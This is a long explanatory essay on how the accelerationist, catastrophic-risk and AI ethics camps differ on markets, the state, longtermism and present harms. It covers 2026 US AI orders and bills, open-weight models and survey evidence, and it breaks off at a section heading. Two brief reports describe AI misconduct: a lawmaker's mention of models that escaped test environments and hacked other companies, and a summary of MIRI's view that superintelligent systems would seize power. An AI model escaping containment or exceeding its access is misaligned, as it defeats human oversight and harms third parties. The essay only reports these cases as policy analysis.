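Trust in markets and trust in government are separate scales, though people who argue about AI policy often treat them as opposites. Someone can trust both, expecting competition to produce good AI and a competent regulator to catch the worst products. Someone else may distrust both, expecting companies to exploit their customers and the police to misuse the AI they buy. Accelerationists trust markets but disagree among themselves about the state. The catastrophic-risk camp would leave most technology to the market but wants the state to steer the most powerful AI, mainly because nobody else could stop every developer at once. The AI ethics camp tends to distrust both markets and the state.

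Researchers who applied the ACF to US AI policy under President Biden found two coalitions. "Innovation regulationists" were libertarian and wanted minimal regulation, while "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. The first coalition had more influence, and the researchers give this as one reason the United States was slow to adopt comprehensive rules. However, grouping people by how much regulation they want puts those who fear AI will cause human extinction with those who fear it will cause wrongful arrests. It also doesn't distinguish people who trust companies from people who merely distrust officials.

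Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, used a finer division of six "worldviews", including accelerationist, safety advocate and public-interest AI. They studied the 10,068 public comments that the White House received in early 2025 while preparing its AI Action Plan, reading 45 closely and using a language model to label the full set with up to two worldviews per comment. The model discarded 485 comments as vague or off-topic. Of the rest, 16 came from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", a broad category that included private individuals and JPMorgan Chase. Companies mostly asked for light regulation, public investment in infrastructure and one federal law in place of many state laws, and they rarely mentioned discrimination. Advocacy groups asked for audits, legal redress and public oversight.

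The labels are less reliable than the close reading. In a trial, two language models gave the same worldview label about 85% of the time, and even when they agreed, both could be wrong. Under the instructions, comments about American leadership in a global race were also to be labeled "national security hawk", although "compete with China" appeared among the typical phrases of an accelerationist. The study therefore can't show precisely how many accelerationists want a free market and how many want a national champion.

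### Markets as a discovery process

Andreessen bases his trust in markets on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather all the scattered facts about what people want and what things cost. Prices convey some of this information. If memory chips become scarce, for example, their price rises, so buyers use fewer and manufacturers make more, even if neither knows what caused the shortage. Sellers who misjudge their customers must learn or close. Andreessen calls the market a "discovery machine" and thinks officials, who are far from both buyer and seller, know too little to replace it. He adds that markets work even when people are selfish, citing David Friedman's remark that people do things for others only out of love, for money or under force. Andreessen prefers money because he thinks love does not scale and force has failed.

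Hayek's argument works well against a government that tries to run the AI industry, but less well against one that forbids a few dangerous products, because banning a model that helps people make biological weapons requires far less knowledge than deciding which models a country needs. Prices also reflect only the costs that someone in the market pays.

Andreessen counts monopolies and cartels among his enemies, along with statism and central planning, and he believes that markets prevent monopolies. The AI industry fits that belief poorly. Tran notes in *The Age of AI Anxiety* (2025) that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the cloud computing that advanced AI depends on, and that large cloud companies also own stakes in developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

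Venture investors reply that regulation would make this concentration worse. Andreessen Horowitz, which Andreessen co-founded, presents itself as a defender of "Little Tech". Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for companies of any size. If compliance costs $2 million a year, a company with $100 billion in revenue spends 0.002% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $5 million in revenue spends 40%. In the submissions that Carvão and colleagues read, another investor, True Ventures, called compulsory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups" and opposed making developers pay for harm that others do with their products. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the government to punish people who commit crimes with AI and to leave software development alone.

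Legislators can protect small firms by adjusting the rules to a company's size, as in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. According to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on LessWrong, anyone who trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would have to publish basic information and report incidents. Annual audits would apply only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Roughly five companies would be large enough to need continuous outside assessment. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, defended it in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) by arguing that not every developer needs the same regulation. Tiered rules address the complaint about start-ups, but not Andreessen Horowitz's other objection,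 that such rules guard against harms nobody has yet seen.

### Accelerationists who want a strong state

The same investors often want government help. The National Venture Capital Association asked for large public spending on research and grants to start-ups. The institute of General Catalyst, another venture firm, called for government and industry to coordinate on a scale without modern precedent. Microsoft and Amazon wanted defence and intelligence agencies to adopt more AI, which both companies sell. Andreessen also accepts some role for government. He counts basic research, welfare programmes and national defence among the things that market wealth pays for, and he wants America to be militarily strong. *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, an essay defending him, gives government a "big role" in research that businesses tend to neglect.

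These requests fit a second kind of accelerationism, in which the nation competes and the state organises the effort. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is an example. Tran says it treats AI as a race to win, with speed first and safeguards later. Libertarians and nationalists could both support the plan while it mainly removed obstacles. But a government that regards AI as a strategic asset has reasons to control AI as well as promote it.

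In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation was voluntary, and officials had no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). But industry executives considered it risky to skip the tests (Ramkumar, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026). OpenAI delayed its latest tools while the administration finished the testing framework. The White House had still not published that framework in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

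Later that month the White House announced a further order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised this way of working with companies instead of regulating them. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the policy a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*.

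A nationalist can accept this arrangement if it keeps America ahead, but a follower of Hayek should find it harder to accept than an ordinary licensing law. Hayek wanted governments to act by general rules announced in advance, so that people could plan around them. Companies cannot plan around criteria that officials keep private and may reinterpret.

### Why market supporters ask for licences and treaties

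The catastrophic-risk camp's case for state control of advanced AI uses the concept of an externality, which most economists who favour markets accept. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the harm from pollution that led some of the conservatives Sabatier and Weible describe to support regulation. Because neither buyer nor seller bears this cost, the market produces too much of whatever causes it.

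Suppose a company expects to gain $100 billion by releasing an AI system, and there is a 1% chance that the system will do $50 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected damage is $500 billion, five times the gain, so the release is a bad bet for society. But if the company's assets are worth $500 billion, courts could take no more than that, so the company expects to lose only 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, and the release is still very profitable. These figures are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever the possible damage is much greater than the company's ability to pay. If the damage were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Lawsuits would therefore deter too little, and the catastrophic-risk camp concludes that someone must check the system before its release.

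Competition makes the problem worse. Two laboratories might each prefer to spend another year testing, provided the other did the same. A laboratory that waits alone loses customers, and the public faces much the same danger because the rival releases anyway. Each therefore does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, and both end up with a result that neither wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that binds both laboratories solves it, because neither then loses customers to the other by waiting.

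The argument also explains why a company might ask the government to regulate it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. Accelerationists suspect that such requests are attempts to keep out competitors. By 2025 OpenAI was warning the White House against layers of law and bureaucracy. Competition had not eased, so a company that wanted rules only to escape a race would have had no reason to change its mind. The change of government in Washington probably mattered more.

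The catastrophic-risk camp's preferred controls follow from where it thinks the danger lies. Licences deal with a race between companies in one country. Limits on computing power let the state focus on a few developers, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge an idea. The limits need regular revision because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. A treaty deals with the same race between countries, where a national licence might only hand the lead to a rival.

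This reasoning shows that markets will take too much risk with dangerous AI, but not that governments will take less. A government that believes it is racing China faces the same temptation as a laboratory racing its competitor, and it can exempt itself from its own rules. MIRI's *The Problem* does not assume that governments are wise. As Oldenburg and Papyshev read it, governments, militaries or laboratories that control ASI would gain immense power only briefly, before the systems themselves held it. MIRI turns to states because they can compel every developer to stop, which no company or charity can do. Someone who trusts the state only to do this can still want low taxes and private schools.

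### Distrust of companies and of the police

In its research philosophy, DAIR puts little faith in either markets or officials. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that it rejects market-driven values and rule by technical experts, and prefers leadership by communities. A federal agency staffed by AI specialists would improve on companies regulating themselves, but it would still be rule by technical experts.

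The hostility to corporate power comes with a specific proposal. Tran wants Congress to separate the ownership of chips, cloud computing and AI models, as it once forced railway companies to give up their coal businesses. Otherwise a company that owns the computers can favour its own models and set the terms on which rivals run theirs. Tran attributes antitrust demands to a group of "skeptics" led by Narayanan and Kapoor, who are outside the ethics camp but share its concern with present harms.

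Advocacy groups' fear of the state is just as concrete. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of American rights groups, gave the White House a list of harms that AI had already caused, which included wrongful arrests as well as denied loans and lost jobs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties online, focused on AI that police and other agencies buy. It wanted them to announce their plans and take public comments before buying, so that outsiders could expose inappropriate uses and products that do not work. Carvão and colleagues also found that advocacy groups refused to let national security dominate AI policy, while Microsoft and Amazon promoted their classified cloud services.

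These critics think governments and technology companies are often partners. When a police force buys a surveillance system, it gains power over the public and the seller gains a customer. Shifting authority between companies and officials does not help the person under surveillance. This is why people in the ethics camp can distrust the state and still demand regulation. They ask for audits, public notice and a right to sue, which limit both officials and companies and depend less on anyone's good judgement.

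Their position has an unresolved difficulty, because breaking up some of the richest companies in history would take a powerful government, which would also run the police and the army. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that some critical scholars consider AI's harms so deeply rooted that governance is futile. Yet the same school of thought favours regulation and influenced the European Union's AI Act.

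### Three proposals for a federal regulator

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

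| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Binding federal safety standards | A licence, with approval before each release | Evaluation and a power to block, without binding federal safety standards |

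The SAFE AI Act takes the externality argument furthest. It would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities, and require meaningful human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

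The sponsors talk more about the failings of companies than about the virtues of government. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said that no industry gets to police itself, and pointed to models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Maloy, the Republican, wanted clear rules and outside checks on the companies' work. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) drew on the example of social media, where Congress had let companies regulate themselves. People can share all three reasons and still disagree about how much to trust the state.

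The bills differ on whether government or private firms should do the testing. Private testers would compete for business and might hire experts faster than a government office could, but a developer that pays its own tester may prefer a lenient one. In a letter published in September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined safety organisations and consumer groups in asking for mandatory standards set by government rather than by the companies. In a separate proposal, ARI argues that government must do the testing at first because no independent private market for it exists yet. Approved private firms could take over gradually, provided the government kept the power to step in.

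Safety advocates do not trust even Anthropic, the company closest to them. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might make it even harder, legally, to stop the release of a dangerous model. Such a bill fits the camp's theory that a company in a race has reasons to weaken the rules, whatever its founders believe.

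Accelerationists will dislike all three bills, though perhaps not equally, since a published law at least tells companies what they must do. The bills also leave out much of what the ethics camp wants. For example, a regulator for the most advanced models would probably do little about police use of older, simpler facial recognition systems.

### Should the state be able to block an open-weight model?

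An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A company that keeps them private can cut off an abusive customer, correct a fault or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes them, which is called an open-weight release, anyone can run and alter the model on their own computers. The company can't recall those copies, so anyone with the power to block the model has to use it before release. Suppose government testers find that a new American model makes it much easier for an amateur to break into computer networks, and its developer wants to publish the weights.

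Libertarian accelerationists would let the developer go ahead. They argue that officials can't foresee all the good uses strangers will find for the model, and that small firms could build on it without paying a larger company for access. They would have the police arrest anyone who uses it to commit a crime. Meta and IBM made related arguments to the White House in 2025. Meta said that open models lower prices and let far more developers take part, and IBM said that wider scrutiny finds flaws and biases sooner.

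Accelerationists who care most about national power would also usually allow the release, because foreign developers who build on American models adopt American technical standards. But the same goal is a reason to block the release if the model would help the Chinese military more than American companies. Anthropic, which also uses national-security arguments, has asked for export restrictions on some model weights. The Trump administration has been lenient so far. Ramkumar reported that the testing framework of August 2026 exempts American open-weight models. But the White House left them off its list of 15 technologies it considers critical to national security, as Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

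The catastrophic-risk camp would generally want the state to have the power to block the model. The developer would gain from a release that nobody could reverse, while strangers bore the damage. The camp need not oppose open models in general, since most are too weak to cause a disaster. Its case is less convincing if people can already download an equally capable model from another country, because blocking the American one would then prevent little harm. This is one more reason the camp wants international agreements.

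The ethics camp's principles support arguments both for and against government control of AI. Open weights reduce the power of a few large companies and let independent researchers look for bias, but they also let anyone commit fraud or make fake sexual images with no company to hold responsible. DAIR's belief in the right to refuse harmful technology supports a government power to block models, but DAIR would want the affected communities to have a say in its use. Anyone who shares EFF's worries about secret government purchases should also object to a Commerce Secretary who blocks models under unpublished criteria.

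On this question, accelerationists could side with people from the ethics camp who fear government censorship. The catastrophic-risk camp could side with other ethics advocates, who want to prevent abuse, and with security officials who want to keep the model from China. Small changes to the example would split both alliances. If Congress published the criteria and gave developers a right of appeal, many of the civil-liberties objections would disappear, but most of the accelerationist ones would remain. If the testers found that the model was no help to hackers but was very good at identifying protesters from photographs, the catastrophic-risk camp would lose most of its interest in blocking it, and the ethics camp would be much more eager to block it.

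## Whose welfare counts, and how far into the future?

A rule that blocks or delays an AI system protects some people and deprives others of its benefits, so anyone judging the rule has to decide whose gains and losses to count. Longtermists, who include many leading figures in the catastrophic-risk camp, want to count everyone who might ever live. The AI ethics camp gives priority to people whom AI is harming now. Accelerationists emphasize sick people who need new medicine soon and the larger, richer population that growth could support. If the camps really disagree about this deep-core question, better evidence about AI will not be enough to reconcile them.

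### The longtermist argument, step by step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the supercluster of galaxies around us contains about 10 trillion stars, and supposed that 10 billion people could live around each. If so, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed.

Bostrom concluded that reducing extinction risk matters far more than saving time, even though this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation can last for one billion, it would lose 1% of its future to a delay of 10 million years, which is the same average loss as from an extra percentage point of extinction risk. Any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

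Greaves and MacAskill's *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) made the argument more exact. It defends strong longtermism, the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future, meaning everything after a date perhaps 100 years away. The paper applies this view to decisions about how to spend money when any cause is open and which career to choose.

1. A person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives.
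2. The expected number of future people is enormous.
3. People today can change the far future, mainly by preventing extinction or by influencing the values of superintelligent AI.
4. Money spent on those aims therefore does much more expected good than money spent on the best near-term causes.

The numbers in the second step vary hugely. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with 10 billion lives a century, there will be 10^14 future lives. If it settles the solar system, there could be 10^27, and conscious machines spread across the Milky Way could bring the total to 10^45. Even a small probability of the larger figures accounts for most of the average, so Greaves and MacAskill treat 10^24 as a cautious estimate. They also consider a much shorter future, citing the philosopher Toby Ord on the new extinction risks that technology creates.

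The paper's example of the best near-term spending is bed nets that protect people from malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper compares this with two ways of reducing extinction risk. Spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the chance that a pandemic kills everyone by about 1 in 2.2 million. Spending $1.2 billion on finding large asteroids would cut the extinction risk from asteroids by 1 in 300 billion. In the table, the column for 10^24 future lives gives the paper's results, and the other columns repeat the calculation with fewer future lives.

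| Expected lives saved by $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^14 future lives | Only the 8 billion people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Pandemic prevention | about 200 million | 0.018 | 0.0000015 |
| Asteroid detection | about 300,000 | 0.00003 | 0.000000002 |

Better health systems would also prevent smaller pandemics, a benefit not counted in the table. Even so, bed nets do more good if humanity has only 10^14 lives ahead of it. For these two projects, strong longtermism depends on giving some probability to space settlement or conscious machines. Greaves and MacAskill reply that there is no known scientific obstacle to either, so it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither will happen.

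### Objections to longtermism

Letting remote possibilities decide the matter can seem fanatical. Thornley gives the example of spending $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money would almost certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections. They answer that refusing all such gambles also has implausible consequences, and that the probabilities may not be so small. The second answer works better for AI than for asteroids, because much of the catastrophic-risk camp puts the danger from AI at several percent or more.

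Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism also depends on adding up benefits to different people. Many people doubt that curing any number of headaches could justify letting someone die. For the same reason, they may refuse to let a child die today in order to very slightly improve the prospects of each of a trillion strangers.

Another objection is that nobody can foresee the distant effects of a decision. A law that slows AI in democracies might prevent a disaster, or it might help a dictatorship take the lead and keep it for centuries. Greaves and MacAskill examine five versions of this objection and think none succeeds. They add that people who are unsure can pay for more research or save their money for later. Extinction is also permanent, so the effect of preventing it does not fade, which makes it easier to reason about than most distant effects. But this only helps someone who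 can tell which policies make extinction less likely.

Economists often discount future benefits, and even a low rate gives the far future almost no weight. At 1% a year, a benefit 500 years away has about 0.7% of its value today (1 divided by 1.01^500). At the same rate, the total welfare of a population that stayed the same size forever would count for only about 100 years of its present welfare. Longtermists accept discounting for the chance that humanity won't survive to receive the benefit, but they reject discounting for time alone, because it makes a death in 500 years matter less than an identical death tomorrow. Andreas Mogensen considers whether to discount for a different reason, that people may owe more to generations close to their own, as they do to their relatives.

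A more basic objection is that nobody wrongs a person who never exists. On "person-affecting" views, morality is about making people's lives good, and the absence of extra happy people is no loss to anyone. Extinction would then be terrible for the people it kills, but the fact that trillions of others would never exist adds nothing to the harm. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people should still try to prevent a long future full of misery, which a badly designed superintelligence could create. This reply relies on the common belief that creating miserable lives is wrong even though nobody has a duty to create happy ones.

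### Fearing catastrophe without longtermism

Suppose a policy would lower the chance of human extinction in the next few years by 0.1 percentage points. Among the 8 billion people alive now, it would save 8 million lives in expectation (0.001 × 8 billion). If a trillion future people also count, it would save another billion. Counting them makes the benefit about 126 times as large, but saving 8 million lives is already a strong reason to act. If saving a life with bed nets costs $4,000, the same rate would justify spending $32 billion on the policy for the sake of people alive now.

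This works only if the risk is near and large. If the risk were one in a million, removing it would save 8,000 expected lives and justify spending only $32 million. A catastrophe 150 years away would kill almost nobody alive today. The pandemic and asteroid projects reduce extinction risk so little that they can compete with bed nets only under longtermism. AI policy could compete without it if the catastrophic-risk camp's estimates are even roughly right.

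Many in the camp now argue from the danger to people alive today. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Hinton and Bengio, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The statement did not mention future generations. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters polled that July agreed with it, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. We can't tell from the statement why each person signed, but people could sign it without accepting longtermism.

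Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers of their own deaths in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

Some campaigners want to talk less about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) believe that AI could cause human extinction, but their paper *From Catastrophic to Concrete* recommends campaigning on jobs, children and mental health. It argues that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. This advice is about persuasion, so campaigners who follow it may still be longtermists.

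### Speed for the living, growth for their descendants

Leaving future people out of the calculation can also support the accelerationist case. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive now and assumes they have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, that average would rise to about 1,400 years. If building it had a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it would still raise life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the resulting medical advances added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

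At a 95% risk, the simple model still favours building superintelligence, since 5% of 1,400 years is 70 years. Most people would refuse that operation, which is a reason to distrust life expectancy as the only measure. The simple model also compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it, though even MIRI wants to build it eventually. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while research makes AI safer. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Discounting future years by 3% annually generally lengthens the best delay, because the centuries of extra life then count for less.

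These results create a problem for safety advocates who drop longtermism. MIRI's halt might last for generations, and most people now alive would die before it ended. Someone who counts only the living could support such a long halt if the risk were extreme and fell very slowly, or if the new medicine added few years of life. Longtermists can defend it much more simply, because even a long delay takes up very little of a billion-year future. The camp can therefore justify urgent precautions without longtermism but may need it to justify a very long ban.

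Häggström calls Bostrom's paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he considers the person-affecting view part of a more plausible ethical view, not the whole truth, and thinks it is worth studying separately.

Accelerationists appeal to the welfare of both the living and the unborn. When Andreessen calls slowing AI a form of murder, he means the deaths of people who already exist, but he also hopes for a population of 50 billion, which would include people not yet born. Growth connects the two groups because it compounds, so a small loss of growth today could leave people in 2126 far poorer. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 7 times larger after a century, and one that grows by 3% is about 19 times larger.

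Concern for future people can therefore support acceleration as well as restraint. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) discusses faster growth and space settlement as possible longtermist projects. Bostrom's 2026 paper also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that humanity is in an especially dangerous period, able to build terrible weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth would shorten this period, so it might improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raised the risk for a while.

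However, the growth argument is weak if faster growth only brings the same future sooner. If humanity has a billion years ahead, reaching prosperity a year earlier is worth about as much as cutting extinction risk by one in a billion. A longtermist should therefore support acceleration only if it improves the long-run chance of survival or leaves it almost unchanged. Accelerationists generally believe it meets this condition and the catastrophic-risk camp believes it doesn't, so the two camps can disagree about AI even if they value future people equally.

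### Priority for people harmed now

The AI ethics camp objects to the way longtermists add up welfare. According to Bristow and colleagues, the catastrophic-risk camp's research expresses mainly utilitarian values (the greatest total benefit for the greatest number, including future generations). The ethics camp's work reflects egalitarian values (equality) or prioritarian ones (extra weight for benefits to the worst off). For example, a government might have to choose between saving ten million comfortable people an hour of paperwork each and stopping a faulty algorithm from cutting off a thousand disabled people's benefits. Simply adding up the benefits might favour reducing the paperwork, but a prioritarian would probably help the thousand disabled people first.

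This priority is also about responsibility. If a police force uses face recognition and arrests the wrong man, he has a claim against the force and the company that sold the software. Someone who might be born in 10,000 years has no comparable claim against either. Many people think that those who cause an injustice must repair it before they pursue larger benefits elsewhere, even if those benefits would help more people. Longtermism is a way to compare how much good each choice would do, which does not settle what wrongdoers owe to the person they have harmed.

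Critics add that longtermists choose their priorities from a comfortable position. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that elites focus on extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies a similar criticism to the rich countries of the global North. It accepts that people should not dismiss extinction risk entirely, but objects to treating it as the most important risk. It accuses those who do of trying to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya as an example.

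In theory, giving priority to the worst off is compatible with strong longtermism, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that their case for strong longtermism holds even with that priority. An AI catastrophe would also kill poor and marginalised people. But someone who accepts this can still object if the money for preventing a catastrophe comes from programmes that help those people now.

The ethics camp cares about the future too. It worries about energy and water use partly for the sake of people not yet born, and Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will last for the foreseeable future. But it objects to letting a huge number of possible lives outweigh the claims of people whom AI is already harming. Gebru and Torres also distrust the origins of longtermism, which they include in their TESCREAL thesis.

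### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many in the ethics camp think that warnings about extinction draw attention and money away from the people AI is hurting today. The journal *Nature* made a similar argument in a 2023 editorial, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes this editorial.

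Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, accuses the companies of creating the distraction deliberately. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions, compares AI executives, who talk about disasters that have not happened, with tobacco companies, which fought regulation by asking for more research into whether smoking was harmful. The European Commission's 2021 list of AI risks did not include societal collapse. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement's wording in a speech and praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

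This sequence fits his theory, but ordinary lobbying and European fears of falling behind could also explain it. He offers no direct evidence that concern about extinction caused the change. Warning that a product could kill everyone is also a risky way to avoid regulation, as the three federal bills of 2026 show. Those bills do little, however, to settle the ethics camp's worry about legislators' attention.

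Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI change ordinary people's concerns. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

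Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later studies also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

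Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first study, it raised their rating of AI's capacity to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In the third, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In every group in the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

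In the second study, however, the extinction headlines reduced the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which was not significant. The failure to replicate the drop is a good reason to treat it as chance, although a small effect remains possible.

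The experiments are good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes a person care less about bias, but they are much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants read a few headlines once, whereas politicians and journalists hear the same warnings for years. Participants could also give every harm a higher rating, but a parliament has limited time and must choose between bills. Some of the studies asked for rankings, which force people to choose, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of the distraction claim on the ratings.

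Both camps can misuse the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce awareness of present ones. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, calls the question contested and says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

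Trippenbach and colleagues later provided some indirect evidence by testing campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers also found that few people searched online for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025. Messages about extinction move so few people that they are unlikely to be crowding out public concern about present harms. They could still draw a foundation's or a minister's attention away from those harms, but nobody has yet tested this in an experiment.

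### A survey of duties to future generations

*Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) found that concern for future generations is widespread. Since it is not peculiar to longtermists, it may not clearly divide the camps. The study surveyed 3,619 people online between November 2024 and January 2025, with about 500 each from the United States, France, Japan, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. Respondents rated twelve principles about duties to future people from 0 to 6.

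Every principle averaged at least 4.7 across the seven countries. Keeping nature and society clean for future people ranked first (5.21), followed by not harming future people (5.10) and ensuring our actions do not end humanity and civilisation (5.06). Maximising the total welfare of present and future people, the principle closest to Bostrom's original argument, ranked tenth (4.84). Ensuring that future people are as well off as people today ranked last (4.71). That principle concerns equality between generations, so its low rank is not evidence against the ethics camp's demand for equality among people alive today.

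The gaps are small, and respondents can agree with a noble principle without giving anything up. The samples from the emerging economies were also younger and more urban than those countries' populations. In China, for example, 92% of respondents lived in cities and 85% had degrees. Most importantly for longtermism, respondents did not have to choose between future generations and people alive now, so someone who gave every duty a 6 could still want to help the living first.

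The survey also described a government that wanted to ban an advanced technology, such as AI or nuclear technology, that would help people now but hurt people in the future. About 36% of respondents were persuaded by the argument that the ban would avoid harm to future people, 33% by the survival of humanity, and only 24% by maximising total welfare. None of the arguments persuaded 11%. People who rejected all the arguments in a scenario had often endorsed the underlying principles, and Hiromitsu and colleagues think many of them objected to the taxes or bans.

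Political ideology made little difference. Conservatives gave slightly lower ratings to a group of principles about survival and avoiding harm, but the gap was under a tenth of a point, and among Americans alone the ratings had no significant link with ideology. An American campaign to protect future generations from AI could therefore find support among both liberals and conservatives, though that support might not last once people learned what they would have to give up.

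## Whose knowledge counts, and who should decide?

People who agree about whose welfare matters may still disagree about who knows how to protect it and, separately, about who has the right to choose. A surgeon usually knows more than a patient about the risks of an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. The patient also knows things the surgeon doesn't, such as how much the pain interferes with work. All three AI camps tend to assume that the people they consider best informed should also be in charge. The difference between knowing and deciding matters for Sabatier's theory because the standard list of deep-core beliefs includes who should take part in public decisions but not what counts as evidence.

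### What each camp accepts as evidence

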